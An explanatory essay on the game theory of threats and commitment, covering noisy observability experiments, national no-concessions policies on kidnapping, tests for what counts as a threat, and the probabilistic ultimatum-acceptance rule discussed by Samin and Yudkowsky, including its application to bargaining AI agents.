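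A refuser needs a sign that conceders can't copy, and anyone can say "I never pay." Bob could instead sign an enforceable contract to forfeit $10,000 if he ever gives in, much like the house buyer's bet. Giving in would then cost him more than losing everything Alice's button can destroy. He could also publish his program's code, if Alice can check that it is the code that actually runs. A conceder could copy this sign only by running the same code, and would then be a refuser.

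### Does a little noise make commitment worthless?

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that moving first can lose all its value if the other player sees the move with even a slight chance of error. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with a game closely based on Bagwell's example. A leader chooses to play firm or soft, and a follower then yields or resists, though the players in the experiment saw only neutral labels. The payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's first.

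| | Follower yields | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays firm** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader plays soft** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

For any fixed move by the follower, the leader earns 1.60 more by playing soft than by playing firm. But a follower who can see the leader's move will yield to a firm leader and resist a soft one. The leader therefore gets 4.80 by playing firm and only 3.20 by playing soft.

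Now suppose the follower sees a report of the leader's move, and the report is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader plays firm, she treats a report of "soft" as a mistake and yields anyway. But then the leader can play soft and get 6.40. The follower can work this out, so she can't remain certain that the leader plays firm. If neither player randomises, the only stable outcome is that the leader plays soft and the follower resists. The same argument works if the report is wrong one time in a million.

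Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on ruling out randomised strategies. If the leader sometimes plays soft, the follower can no longer dismiss a report of "soft" as a mistake. In one stable outcome of Huck and Müller's game with 1% errors, the leader plays firm 99% of the time, and the follower always yields after a report of "firm" and yields about half the time after a report of "soft". The leader earns about 4.78 on average, almost as much as with perfect observation, and still earns 4.60 with 10% errors. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, showed that games with more players usually also have at least one outcome close to that under perfect observation.

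Huck and Müller tested 120 economics students in Berlin, split into three groups. Leaders put their choice inside an envelope, and a numbered chip drawn from an urn determined whether the report on the outside would be true. The chance of a false report was zero, 1% or 10%, depending on the group. Everyone played five rounds, each against a new partner. With 1% errors, the number of leaders who played firm rose from 13 out of 20 in the first round to 19 in the last. With 10% errors, it rose from seven to 14, and in a separate ten-round session it settled at nine out of 11.

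Followers acted on the report, although Bagwell's argument requires them to ignore it. After a report of "firm", they resisted only 7.5% of the time, compared with 10.4% when they could see the leader's move with certainty. Leaders learned they could rely on this. The stakes were small and the game was simple, but the result is good evidence that people don't reason themselves out of believing a fairly reliable signal.

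Bagwell's argument also depends on the follower having no doubts before looking. The threatener in the inspection example is unsure, because it knows that some targets refuse and others don't, so it can learn something even from an imperfect inspection. For most refusers, the small number of other refusers is probably a bigger problem than the noise itself.

### Threateners who don't look

A threatener may also simply not bother to inspect. *The Fragility of Commitment* covers the case in which a follower can see the leader's move perfectly but has to pay a small cost to look. In many standard games, the players then end up with the same payoffs as if looking were impossible. A follower who already expects a certain move won't pay to check it, and a leader whom nobody checks has no reason to commit. (The value of commitment comes back if the players are allowed to be less than fully rational.)

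In the example with 10% refusers, a perfect inspection would spare the threatener from carrying out one threat for every ten targets, which is worth only 1 per target. If the burden of inspecting a target is greater than that, the threatener does better to threaten everyone without inspecting. So when refusers are rare, it is up to them to make their policies easy to read.

Not looking can also be a deliberate tactic. A commenter on Daniel Kokotajlo's 2019 post *The Commitment Races problem* objected that a commitment is useless unless the other side learns of it, and that the other side can avoid learning of it. In Chicken, a driver can put on a blindfold. The other driver then gains nothing by throwing their steering wheel out of the window, because the blindfolded driver won't see it. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw out a wheel. The commenter suggested adding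 a scanner that beeps if the other car swerves, so that a blindfolded driver could still avoid some crashes.

Kokotajlo replied that putting on a blindfold is itself a commitment to act on what the driver already believes, in the hope that the other driver will see the blindfold and adjust. The blindfold cuts communication in only one direction, since the other driver can still look. He also did not think that a scanner clearly helps, because a driver with a blindfold and a scanner loses to one with only a blindfold. The better choice depends on what each driver expects of the other, and if both guess wrong they may still crash.

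This reply seems right, and it applies to threateners too. A policy of never inspecting targets works only if the targets can see that the threatener follows it. They then gain nothing by becoming refusers and may as well pay. But if they don't know about the policy, many may become refusers in the hope of being spared, and the threatener loses 10 on each one it threatens.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, argued that an artificial superintelligence could resist pressure from another agent's commitments by not simulating that agent until it had made its own commitment. Within days, the post's author found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and no longer thought that resisting was that easy.

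### Prediction instead of announcement

The condition *r* > *d*/(*d* + *c*) can hold even if the target announces nothing. The threatener can estimate *r* from a contract, a past refusal, or a simulation that the target knows nothing about. *The Commitment Races problem* describes an extreme version in which many others observe an agent's thoughts and base their decisions on them, so the agent cannot bluff or keep a real commitment secret.

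A good prediction is in some ways better for a refuser than an announcement. The prediction depends on what the target would do, so conceders can't benefit from just claiming they would refuse. The threatener can also make a new prediction before each threat. If the owner of the bomb had simulated the former slave's reaction just before asking for the coconut, it wouldn't have mattered that the owner had forgotten about the change.

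Refusing can be better than conceding even if the threatener's predictions are imperfect. Suppose the threatened harm is 60, the demand is 45, and the threatener threatens only targets it predicts will concede. If its predictions are right with probability *a*, a refuser loses 60 × (1 − *a*) on average and a conceder loses 45 × *a*. Refusing is better when *a* is above 4/7, or about 57%. At 99%, a refuser loses 0.6 on average and a conceder about 44.6.

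This makes refusing an easy choice only if the threatener acts on its predictions. When only 10% of targets refuse, the threatener has no reason to act on its predictions until they are about 97.6% accurate. At 95% accuracy it threatens everyone, and the refuser loses 60. Before adopting a policy of refusal, an agent should therefore ask both how accurate the prediction is and whether a prediction of refusal would change what the threatener does.

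If nobody could have known that the agent would refuse, its refusal did not affect whether the threat was made. Even an updateless agent, which judges its plan before any threat arrives, has no reason to plan to refuse an isolated threat of this kind, because it would lose 60 instead of 45 and prevent nothing. But few threats are completely isolated. If a thousand people use the same program as Bob, a threatener who meets a few refusals will soon learn what the rest will do, so the first users to refuse take the larger loss and protect the others.

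### Governments that refuse to pay kidnappers

The United States and the United Kingdom have both tried to be seen refusing hostage-takers' demands. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins 2018) traces the American policy to March 1973, when terrorists in Khartoum took two American diplomats hostage and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. Asked about the case at a press conference, President Nixon said that the United States would not give in to blackmail. The terrorists killed the diplomats hours later, and Nixon's answer became general policy.

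The best evidence that refusing helps is that kidnappings increase when governments make concessions. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, divided countries into three groups by how often they made concessions, then used a statistical model to find points at which the average rate of kidnappings changed. From 2001 to 2013, kidnappers' successes in negotiations led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26% to 57%.

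Simple counts of victims suggest that refusal doesn't deter kidnappers. The database of terrorist incidents from 1970 to 2016 that Jenkins used lists 356 kidnappings of Americans, 149 of British citizens, 143 of French citizens and 108 of German citizens. The United States and Britain, which have the clearest policies of refusal, have the highest counts. Kidnappings of Americans also didn't clearly fall after 1973, with 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s and 118 in the 1990s. These counts don't adjust for how many citizens of each country were living or travelling in dangerous places, so they can't rule out that the policy prevented some kidnappings of Americans.

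More recent data from the think tank New America cover 1,185 Westerners taken hostage since 2001 (*American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die*, 2017). Americans were the largest national group, with 225 hostages, followed by Italians (*New Report Shows American Hostages Are Twice As Likely to Die*, 2017). The full study, *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, found no clear evidence that kidnappers target Americans less often because of the policy.

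The policy does seem to affect how kidnappings end. PBS reported from the same data that Americans made up just under a fifth of the hostages but 41 of the 90 whom their captors killed. Another 14 were British. In an interview with WOSU Public Media (2019), Joel Simon cited New America's finding that 81% of European Union hostages held by jihadist groups went free, compared with 25% of Americans. Jenkins points out that some of this gap may be due to jihadists' particular hostility towards the United States.

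The two sets of findings are easier to reconcile if kidnappers often don't choose their victims by nationality. Jenkins found little evidence that they do. In war zones they tend to take whoever they can, and criminal gangs sometimes sell their captives to terrorist groups. The captors consider the hostage's government and its policy only after the kidnapping. Under those conditions, a ransom paid by one government encourages kidnappings of all foreigners, while a refusal by another mostly hurts its own citizens. An agent that refuses threats is in the same position if those making the threats can't distinguish it from the many others who give in.

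American policy has also been hard to read. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran, hoping Iran would secure the release of American hostages in Lebanon. Some hostages went free, while kidnappers took others. A government that says it never pays and then pays in secret is only pretending to refuse, and its later refusals are less believable once the secret comes out. The policy has also never stopped families and employers from paying. Of the 356 kidnappings of Americans, 118 were by unknown perpetrators, who Jenkins thinks were mostly criminal gangs after cash. Such gangs had no reason to care whether the money came from the US government or a victim's family.

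Some groups gain from killing a hostage. Jenkins describes terrorists who want publicity, or who make demands they know a government will reject so that they can blame it for the death. In the formula, *c* is then negative, and a reputation for refusing can't make the threat unprofitable. These killings are therefore not evidence against refusing people who would lose by carrying out their threats.

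Kidnappers in Argentina in the 1970s noticed a refusal and responded to it. The government took a hard line after the first terrorist kidnappings, and Jenkins reports that urban guerrillas then turned to companies, which paid. Ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The hard line may well have protected officials, but partly by making business executives the targets.

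Jenkins concludes that what happens to the kidnappers matters more than any policy on concessions. Families in the United States have routinely paid ransoms, yet kidnapping by ordinary criminals is uncommon there because the police usually catch the kidnappers and the courts punish them severely. Kidnappers face that penalty whether or not the family pays, so if it is likely and heavy enough, it can deter even those who are certain of getting the money.

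## What counts as a threat to an agent that refuses threats

The prison sentence that deters kidnappers looks a lot like a threat. Prison is bad for the prisoner and expensive for the state, and the state announces the penalty in advance to change how people behave. A kidnapper with a strict policy of ignoring threats would have to ignore this penalty too. A homeowner with the same policy might throw away the bank's letter about missed payments and lose the house.

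An agent that refuses threats needs a test for what counts as one. A threatener who knows the test can shape a demand so that it doesn't count as a threat, just as Alice could fit the size of her demand to Bob's limit. Some tests depend on the threatener's costs or motives, and others on how the target's situation changes. Most philosophical work on coercion since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay has focused on the latter, according to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*.

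### The threatener's costs

The distinction between threats and warnings gives a simple test: an announcement is a threat if the speaker would lose by carrying it out. By this test the bank's letter is only a warning, and the homeowner should pay. (If the house were worth less than the legal fees, the same letter would be a threat.)

But threateners can change what they stand to lose. Pressing the button costs Alice $500. Suppose a friend signs a contract to pay her $600 if she presses it. She would come out $100 ahead, so by this test she is only warning Bob, and a program that heeds warnings will pay her. Some threateners would lose nothing even without a contract. A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, a forum post about how to define the term, imagined someone who enjoys blowing up cars and wants $10,000 not to blow up yours. The commenter still considered this blackmail.

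Whether an act counts as a threat can also depend on how far ahead one looks at its consequences. In *Is that a threat?*, Schiller describes two people who want the last slice of pizza. One says she will punch the other if he takes it. Punching him gains her nothing now and might get her arrested, but if she expects many more such disputes, a reputation for punching people may be worth that risk. Similarly, a state may spend more on jailing a tax evader than he owes, but jailing him keeps other people paying.

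### The threatener's motives

Another test is whether the act would make sense even if it changed nobody's behaviour. Exiling murderers would make sense, because it protects the people they leave behind. Crucifying people who don't pay their taxes makes sense only if it frightens others into paying. Under this test, a landlord who evicts a tenant to let the flat to someone who will pay isn't making a threat. A bank that promises to burn its own cash during a robbery is making one, since burning the cash is pointless unless the promise keeps robbers away.

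This test also deals with Alice's contract, because she arranged it only to influence Bob. But a target can't see motives directly, and the wording of a demand is poor evidence of them. Schiller defines a threat as an attempt to change the game the target is playing, and a warning as information about the game as it already is. Someone who shouts that a rope bridge will break is giving a warning. A parent who doesn't want to go to the cinema, and tells a child that going could leave no time for ice cream, is making a threat that sounds like a warning. Schiller calls such threats covert, and notes that the speaker can later deny having made them.

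Suppose bandits tell some farmers to hand over half their wheat or die. If the bandits could easily kill the farmers and take all the wheat, they have a reason to attack whether or not threats work, and the farmers should probably hand over half. All bandits then have a reason to seem willing to kill, including those who would ride away if the farmers refused.

### Worse off than what?

E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* lists Nozick's conditions for coercion. Two of them are that the threat makes an action much less attractive to the target and that the threatener makes the threat for that purpose. To tell threats from offers, Nozick also needed a baseline against which to compare the target's prospects. According to *Coercion* (2026), an ethics handout, his baseline was the ordinary course of events, and he counted a proposal as a threat if it would make some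 action turn out worse for the target than usual. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that a merchant who raises prices also makes customers worse off than before, but is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt preferred a "subtraction" baseline, which is what would happen without the proposer's contribution.

To decide whether a proposal is a threat, Nozick sometimes compared it with the normal course of events and sometimes with what morality requires. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses two of his cases. In one, an owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip a beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but Nozick counts it as a threat because morality requires no beatings at all. In the other, a drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now also demands that the addict perform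 a disagreeable task. Morality, we may suppose, requires him to supply no drugs, so Nozick counts this proposal as a threat by comparing it with the usual $20 sale instead.

A threatener could easily cheat an agent that used only the normal course of events as its baseline for what counts as a threat. The threatener could harm the agent every day without asking for anything, wait until the harm had become normal, and then charge the agent for days without harm. A moral baseline would prevent this, but only if both sides agree about what morality requires. Suppose a passer-by will save a drowning child only if you pay $1,000. This proposal is a threat if the passer-by has a duty to save the child, and an offer otherwise.

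The forum post *extortion and trade negotiations* shows how often people disagree about the baseline. During the Cuban missile crisis, the American baseline was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviet baseline was that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. Negotiators also try to move the baseline, for example by saying that they personally have no quarrel with you but aren't sure they can control their army once it arrives. The post suggests that a known baseline matters more than exactly the right one, because people can adjust to it. That is sensible advice for parties who want to get along, but a threatener has no reason to accept a baseline that makes its demand a threat.

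One proposed neutral baseline is what the other party would do if it thought the target didn't respond to incentives. This is close to the test of motives. A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* described a way around it. People who deal with an agent that uses this baseline gain by turning themselves into sadists, because they would then hurt the agent by default and could demand something for holding back. The commenter added that they would not have become sadists if they had expected the agent to ignore incentives, so perhaps the agent should consider why they changed.

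### Where the tests disagree

In this table, "yes" means the case is a threat under the test at the top of the column. The last column uses a subtraction baseline.

| Case | Would carrying it out be a loss? | Is it pointless unless it changes behaviour? | Is the target worse off than without the other party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lender repossesses a house | No | No | No, there would have been no loan |
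| A state jails a thief | Yes, counting only this thief | Partly | Yes |
| A bank burns its cash during a robbery | Yes | Yes | No |
| A boulder rolls towards a car | No | No | Yes |
| An animal charges | Perhaps, since it could get hurt | No | Yes |
| An agent has made itself unable to back down | Depends on what it now wants | Not now, but the change was | Yes |
| A subordinate delivers a demand and can't negotiate | Not for the subordinate | Not for the subordinate | Yes |

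A robber who ignores any promise that the other side would be worse off for carrying out has to ignore the bank's promise, and will leave with a bag of ashes. Under the subtraction baseline, the robber gets nothing either way and can stay at home. The distinction between a bank that is only defending its property and a robber who threatens to blow up the bank unless it pays seems right, but it relies on a rule about who owns the money. A general test for threats would have to work for an agent with any goals, including the robber's.

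The boulder causes the opposite problem. A baseline test counts it as a threat because the driver would be better off without it, but refusing to swerve would be absurd. The test must therefore also require that some agent chose to put the target in this position. Most animals don't meet that condition either. A charging bull knows nothing about the driver's policy, and standing firm won't discourage the next one.

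### Boulders that someone made

The AI safety researcher Mikhail Samin would have an agent refuse whatever somebody shaped in the expectation that others would yield. An agent using this rule swerves to avoid a natural boulder. If another agent has turned itself into a boulder because it expected some drivers to swerve, that is a threat, even if it never tried to predict this driver in particular. The rule also tells a tenant to pay the rent when the landlord would evict in order to let the flat to someone else, provided that the landlord hasn't changed their own preferences to make this true. (In many games, Samin would have the agent give in some of the time, just rarely enough that the threat doesn't pay.)

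Samin's rule also applies to subordinates: the target should look past the messenger to whoever sent the messenger and stands to gain. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* quotes Schelling's observation that a firm that hands its debts to a collection agency can no longer hear the debtors' pleas. Some customer service staff are in a similar position. They keep their jobs by sending angry customers away with nothing, so arguing with them does little good.

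Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, objected that the target may not know where a boulder came from. Samin had also advised refusing any threat from an agent whose payoffs are unknown, but a driver who sees only a boulder knows nothing about anyone's payoffs and should still swerve. Dai concluded that agents still have an incentive to make themselves look like part of nature, or to avoid modelling others in any detail.

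The objection is strongest when natural hazards are common. Suppose a driver meets 100 natural boulders a year, and loses 1 point by swerving and 100 by colliding. Swerving every time loses 100 points a year, while never swerving loses 10,000. Even if never swerving deterred every disguised agent, it would be the better policy only if more than 9,900 of them would otherwise turn up each year. With fewer than that, a driver who can't tell them from natural boulders should swerve, and the disguised agents get what they want.

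Samin replied that the target can sometimes act against suspicious hazards. If some agents could turn into animals, for example, it could sometimes tranquillise an animal that charges at it. Random checks could also deter disguised threats. If a disguised agent gains 1 when the driver swerves and loses 20 when a check exposes it, checking 5% of boulders makes the disguise unprofitable on average, since 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05. This only helps if a check can reveal who pushed the boulder. A protection racket that secretly sets fires and then sells fire insurance is hard to tell from an honest insurer, who also has good reason to describe how badly a fire would hurt.

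An agent that correctly recognises a threat and refuses it can still suffer a large loss. The decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, unless some other agent will accept a loss to punish particular ways of making decisions. His example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with an extra option, Nuke, that gives both players −100. A player can demand that the other cooperate while it defects, and threaten to use Nuke otherwise. Nobody has a reason to threaten a rock this way, so an agent benefits from being like a rock in how it responds to threats.

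The forum question *Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”* (2025) replies with a threatener that nukes even rocks. It accepts the occasional −100 so that its other victims see no advantage in becoming rocks. Under Samin's rule, the target should refuse, since this threatener adopted its policy because it expected others to yield. The target then gets −100 from a threatener that had already planned for some refusals.

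### A classifier for exploitation

*Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* suggests that people may call something blackmail simply because they feel they shouldn't cooperate, without seeing why. The rule "Don't respond to blackmail" would then rely mostly on intuition to identify blackmail. Kokotajlo has suggested building that intuition into an agent. His agent chooses whatever it expects to be best, but it also has a classifier that judges whether imagined situations would amount to "me being exploited". The agent rejects any action that triggers the classifier strongly enough. A variant instead treats exploitation as an enormous loss when it weighs its options.

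An adversary would look for an exploitative demand that the agent's classifier lets through. If it can simulate the agent, it can test demands on the copy until it finds one. Suppose the classifier misses one exploitative demand in a million. That error rate is excellent against an adversary that makes a single attempt, but one that tests ten million different demands on a copy should expect to find about ten that get through, and it needs to send only one of them.

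Kokotajlo thinks this may not be a hard problem. He argues that an agent facing much smarter adversaries is probably in trouble anyway, and that the agent can classify the search for a loophole as exploitation. If someone used a simulation of the agent and a lot of computing power to find a demand that would take much of its property without triggering the classifier, that demand and anything vaguely resembling it would count as exploitation. The agent would be vulnerable only if it didn't know the adversary had a simulation. Kokotajlo also suggests letting the agent revise its classifier through moral and philosophical reasoning, while applying the classifier to that reasoning so that nobody can use the reasoning to exploit the agent.

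This is a good reply when the agent can find out how the other side arrived at its demand, but an agent with public code usually can't. Anyone might have a copy, and a demand that took ten million attempts to find may look the same as one that took a single attempt. If the agent assumes that every proposal came from a long search, it will also turn away an honest supplier who ran the copy to check that an order form would work. It could instead ask for evidence of how the other side prepared its proposal, but only some trading partners would be able or willing to provide it.

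### When the test is too broad

An agent can lose more by using a test that catches every threat than by conceding to the threats, because the test may also reject good trades. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 proposals, of which ten are threats that would each take 45 from it and 990 are trades worth 5 each. If it concedes to all ten threats, it loses 450. If it uses a test that stops them all but also rejects a tenth of the trades, it loses 495. The test is then better only if conceding would attract more threats.

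Such mistakes are easy to make because ordinary bargaining is full of conditional demands. *extortion and trade negotiations* describes trade talks as a series of threats to walk away. If a customer tells a supplier to cut prices by 5% or lose the contract, the customer may be bluffing, or may have found a cheaper alternative, which the supplier should be glad to know. An agent that refuses both demands as threats will lose good customers, and one that also treats the shout about the rope bridge as a threat will ignore a warning that could keep it safe.

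A broad test can count the refusal of threats as a threat. By the tests of cost and motive, a responder in the Ultimatum game who commits to rejecting every offer below 5 is making a threat. A proposer who refuses threats would have to ignore that commitment and offer 1, and both would get nothing.

One way out is to exempt demands for a fair share, but this works only if the parties agree on what is fair. An even split seems fair between two strangers dividing 10, but much less fair to a silk merchant who meets five highwaymen in a row, each offering not to burn the silk in exchange for half of it, and is left with about 3%.

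## Conceding with a probability that leaves the threatener no profit

An agent that rejects every offer below its fair share can end up with nothing because of a one-cent disagreement. Arbital's *Ultimatum game* describes two agents dividing $10, where the responder thinks its fair share is $5 and the proposer thinks $4.99 is enough for the responder. If the responder rejects anything below $5, an offer of $4.99 leaves them both with nothing. But if it accepts slightly unfair offers, a proposer who knows its policy will always make one.

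Yudkowsky proposes that the responder accept an unfair offer with a probability that makes it worth slightly less to the proposer, on average, than a fair one. The proposer then has no reason to make unfair offers on purpose. If the proposer makes one anyway, perhaps because they sincerely disagree about what is fair, the responder still has a good chance of getting something. In 2024 Samin set out the rule as a general way to deal with threats and ultimatums.

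### Deriving the rule for the Ultimatum game

Suppose the sum is 10 and the responder thinks 5 each is fair. A proposer who offers *x* keeps 10 − *x* if the responder accepts. If the responder accepts with probability *p*, the proposer earns *p* × (10 − *x*) on average, compared with a certain 5 from a fair offer. The unfair offer is the worse choice as long as

*p* < 5/(10 − *x*).

The responder therefore accepts an offer of 4 just under 5/6 of the time, and an offer of 1, which would leave the proposer with 9, just under 5/9 of the time.

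| Offer | Accepted just under | Responder's average under the rule | Responder's average with a fixed threshold of 5 | How often people accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 3.33 | 0 | 79% |
| 3 | 71% | 2.14 | 0 | 45% |
| 2 | 63% | 1.25 | 0 | 27% |
| 1 | 56% | 0.56 | 0 | 20% |

The acceptance probability must be just under 5/6 because at exactly 5/6, a proposer would earn 5 on average whether it offered 4 or 5, so it would lose nothing by making the unfair offer. The responder should also go slightly further below the break-even point as offers get worse, so that a proposer who is already being unfair does not gain by being more unfair.

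Other rules also protect the responder but waste more. One of Samin's readers suggested accepting with a probability equal to the share on offer, such as 40% for an offer of 4. The proposer still earns the most by offering 5, but the responder earns an average of only 1.60 from an offer of 4 and turns down half of all fair offers.

The last column of the table comes from *Ultimatum game*, which collects results from experiments with people. People accept a $4 offer about as often as the rule would, but reject lower offers far more often. Offering $3 earned proposers about $3.15 on average, compared with $4.80 for an even split. Responders who scored well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how readily someone questions a tempting wrong answer, accepted $4 about 92% of the time. Offering them $4 was therefore worth $5.52, so a proposer who knew this could have earned more by being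 slightly unfair to them.

A responder that others can't read may have good reason to be harsh. Suppose it accepts offers of $3 70% of the time, which makes such an offer worth $4.90 to the proposer. If more than one responder in 14 is a softer type that accepts $3 90% of the time, a proposer who can't tell them apart does better to offer everyone $3. The responder then has to reject more often to make up for the soft ones. An inspected agent doesn't have this problem, because the proposer knows which type it is facing.

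### Chicken and Alice's button

In the game of Chicken described earlier, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, the one who swerves gets −1, and both get −100 in a crash. Samin takes the fair outcome to be a coin toss that decides who swerves, which is worth 2 to each driver on average. Suppose one driver instead commits to going straight. If the other swerves with probability *p*, the committed driver earns

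5 × *p* − 100 × (1 − *p*) = 105 × *p* − 100,

which is less than 2 as long as *p* is below 102/105, or about 97%. So the second driver swerves just under 97.1% of the time, and they crash about once in 35 encounters.

| Response to a driver committed to going straight | Committed driver's average | Responding driver's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | 5 | −1 |
| Swerve just under 102/105 of the time | Just under 2 | About −3.8 |
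| Never swerve | −100 | −100 |

Swerving every time would mean a smaller loss in any one encounter, but it would make the commitment worth 5, so every driver who knew this would commit. Never swerving also deters them, but it causes a crash whenever a driver commits anyway.

The rule helps Bob much less. Alice gets nothing if she makes no threat, so he only needs to make a threat lose her money on average. If she demands *d* and pressing the button costs her *c*, he should pay with a probability below *c*/(*d* + *c*), which is one minus her critical risk. With *c* at $500, he would pay a demand for $1,000 just under a third of the time and a demand for $4,000 just under 11% of the time. If she always carries out her threats, he loses about $7,000 on average to the first demand and $9,300 to the second, compared with $10,000 if he never paid. The rule saves a lot in Chicken because a crash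 is terrible for the committed driver as well, so a small chance of one is enough to deter commitment. When a threat costs little to carry out compared with the demand, the target has to refuse so often that he does little better than if he always refused.

### Why reading the policy doesn't help a threatener

If Bob's program follows the probabilistic rule instead of a fixed limit, a threatener who reads it finds that every possible demand has some chance of being paid but loses money on average. In the Ultimatum game, a proposer who reads the responder's policy does best by offering 5.

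Threatening something worse doesn't help either, because these formulas don't include the size of the harm to the target. By contrast, a target that compares *d* with *q* × *h* will concede more to avoid a greater harm. A proposer also gains nothing by committing first. If it binds itself to offer 4, the responder still accepts just under 5/6 of the time.

Proposers can use the same rule. If a robot rejects everything below $9, *Ultimatum game* recommends offering it $9 at most 55% of the time, provided that the robot, like Samin's man-made boulders, is somebody's design and not part of nature.

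### What the rule needs

This rule requires the target to know what the threatener stands to gain and lose. Suppose Alice convinces Bob that pressing the button would cost her $5,000, when it would really cost $500. He would then pay a demand for $1,000 almost 5/6 of the time, and she would earn about $750 per threat. Threateners therefore want a target that follows this rule to think carrying out the threat would be expensive for them, although they usually want it to seem cheap. Samin would refuse outright if the payoffs were unknown. If the target knows a little about them, Samin advises giving in rarely enough to be sure the threat is unprofitable.

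Yudkowsky pointed out in 2013 that a refusal must also leave the proposer worse off, given its alternatives. If a proposer whose offer of 4 is refused can try the next responder without losing anything, it will soon find one that accepts and keep 6. The 5/6 figure is correct only if the proposer has one chance.

A driver whose die has come up "go straight" would gain 99 by swerving after all, so the other driver also has to believe there will be no second roll. The threatener must also be unable to predict the roll. If it can run a copy of the target's program with the same random numbers, it can wait for a moment when the program will give in. A public lottery drawn after the threatener makes its demand would solve both problems, provided the target has bound itself to obey the result. One of Samin's readers asked how anyone could do this in real life without seeming to gamble with people's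 lives. One suggestion was to publish statistics on what one had done in similar situations, without showing the dice.

The agent's standard of fairness also has to stay fixed. If a responder lowers its standard after repeated low offers, proposers have a reason to keep making them. Samin thinks that children who play together can reasonably learn from rejections what the others find fair, but that an agent dealing with strangers probably shouldn't adjust its standard, and certainly not towards an unequal split.

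### When both sides think they deserve more than half

Two agents with different fixed ideas of fairness can both lose out even if neither is trying to exploit the other. Suppose they are dividing 10 and each thinks it deserves 6. The proposer offers 4, which would leave it with 6. The responder thinks the proposer deserves only 4, so it accepts just under 4/6 of the time, which keeps the proposer's average gain just below 4. As a result, both get nothing in just over a third of their dealings.

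| Share of 10 that each side thinks it deserves | Responder accepts just under | Average total the two receive |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 82% | 8.2 |
| 6 | 67% | 6.7 |
| 7 | 43% | 4.3 |
| 8 | 25% | 2.5 |
| 9 | 11% | 1.1 |

The harm from a disagreement grows with its size, from minor to disastrous. One critic of the rule worried that real negotiations, which involve many issues at once, could easily produce disagreements large enough to be disastrous.

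The agents also have to apply the rule before they make any binding commitment. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If neither can immediately check what the other has done, both may do this. Neither successor could then accept 40%, even with a low probability.

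### Threateners who ignore the policy

Samin argues that threatening an agent that follows this rule never makes sense, because the threat leaves whoever makes it slightly worse off. But the loss may be very small. A driver who insists on going straight loses a tiny fraction of a point compared with the fair coin toss, while the other driver drops from 2 to about −3.8. A small extra motive, such as spite or a reputation that impresses softer drivers, would be enough to make the threat worthwhile.

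The target can make threats less profitable by yielding less often, but this also worsens its own results against threateners who aren't deterred. If it swerves only 90% of the time, the committed driver averages −5.5, which is 7.5 worse than the fair outcome, but the target averages −10.9 against anyone who goes straight regardless. How far the target should lower its probability of swerving therefore depends on how many threateners will respond to the policy, which the rule doesn't specify.

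### No theory yet produces the rule

The arithmetic shows that the rule makes unfair demands unprofitable. It doesn't show that a rational agent would adopt the rule, or what determines the fair share. Wei Dai asked Samin whether anyone could state a decision theory precisely enough to derive these outcomes mathematically. One commenter recalled Yudkowsky saying at a party, about a year earlier, that this was an open problem. Samin answered only that he would be moderately surprised if the leading candidate theories preferred some other policy.

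*Ultimatum game* describes a case that updateless decision theory leaves unresolved. Suppose an updateless responder faces a proposer that makes the offer that is best for itself, given how the responder will react. The responder does best with a policy of rejecting everything below $9, and the proposer offers $9. If both are updateless, each wants the other to have to accept its policy, and the theory doesn't determine which one succeeds. Yudkowsky's rule settles this by adding a standard of fairness from outside the theory.

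Wei Dai has worked on the problem since 2009 and says he has made little progress. He doesn't know how to generalise what Yudkowsky would do in one game into a decision theory, even informally. Yudkowsky agreed that there is a basic structural issue he can't resolve. He said he had been describing properties that a solution would need, and did not claim to have derived a solution from first principles.

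### Stepping down from different ideas of fairness

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Yudkowsky made an earlier proposal, without randomization, for agents that disagree about fairness. He considers two programs that can read each other's code and play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. One program offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in the fourth if the other cooperates in all four. The program making the offer would then get 14 and the other would get 9. Accepting is better than getting 8, but a program known to accept would get this offer from everyone.

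His principle is that an agent should accept less than its fair share only if the other side also ends up with less than the agent considers fair. Suppose you think 12 each is fair, while the other program thinks the fair result is 11 for you and 13 for itself. If you agree to 11 and 13, the other program gains from having a self-serving idea of fairness. But you can safely agree to 10 for you and 11 for the other program. Both of you then get more than 8, and the other program gets less than the 12 it would have had by accepting your split.

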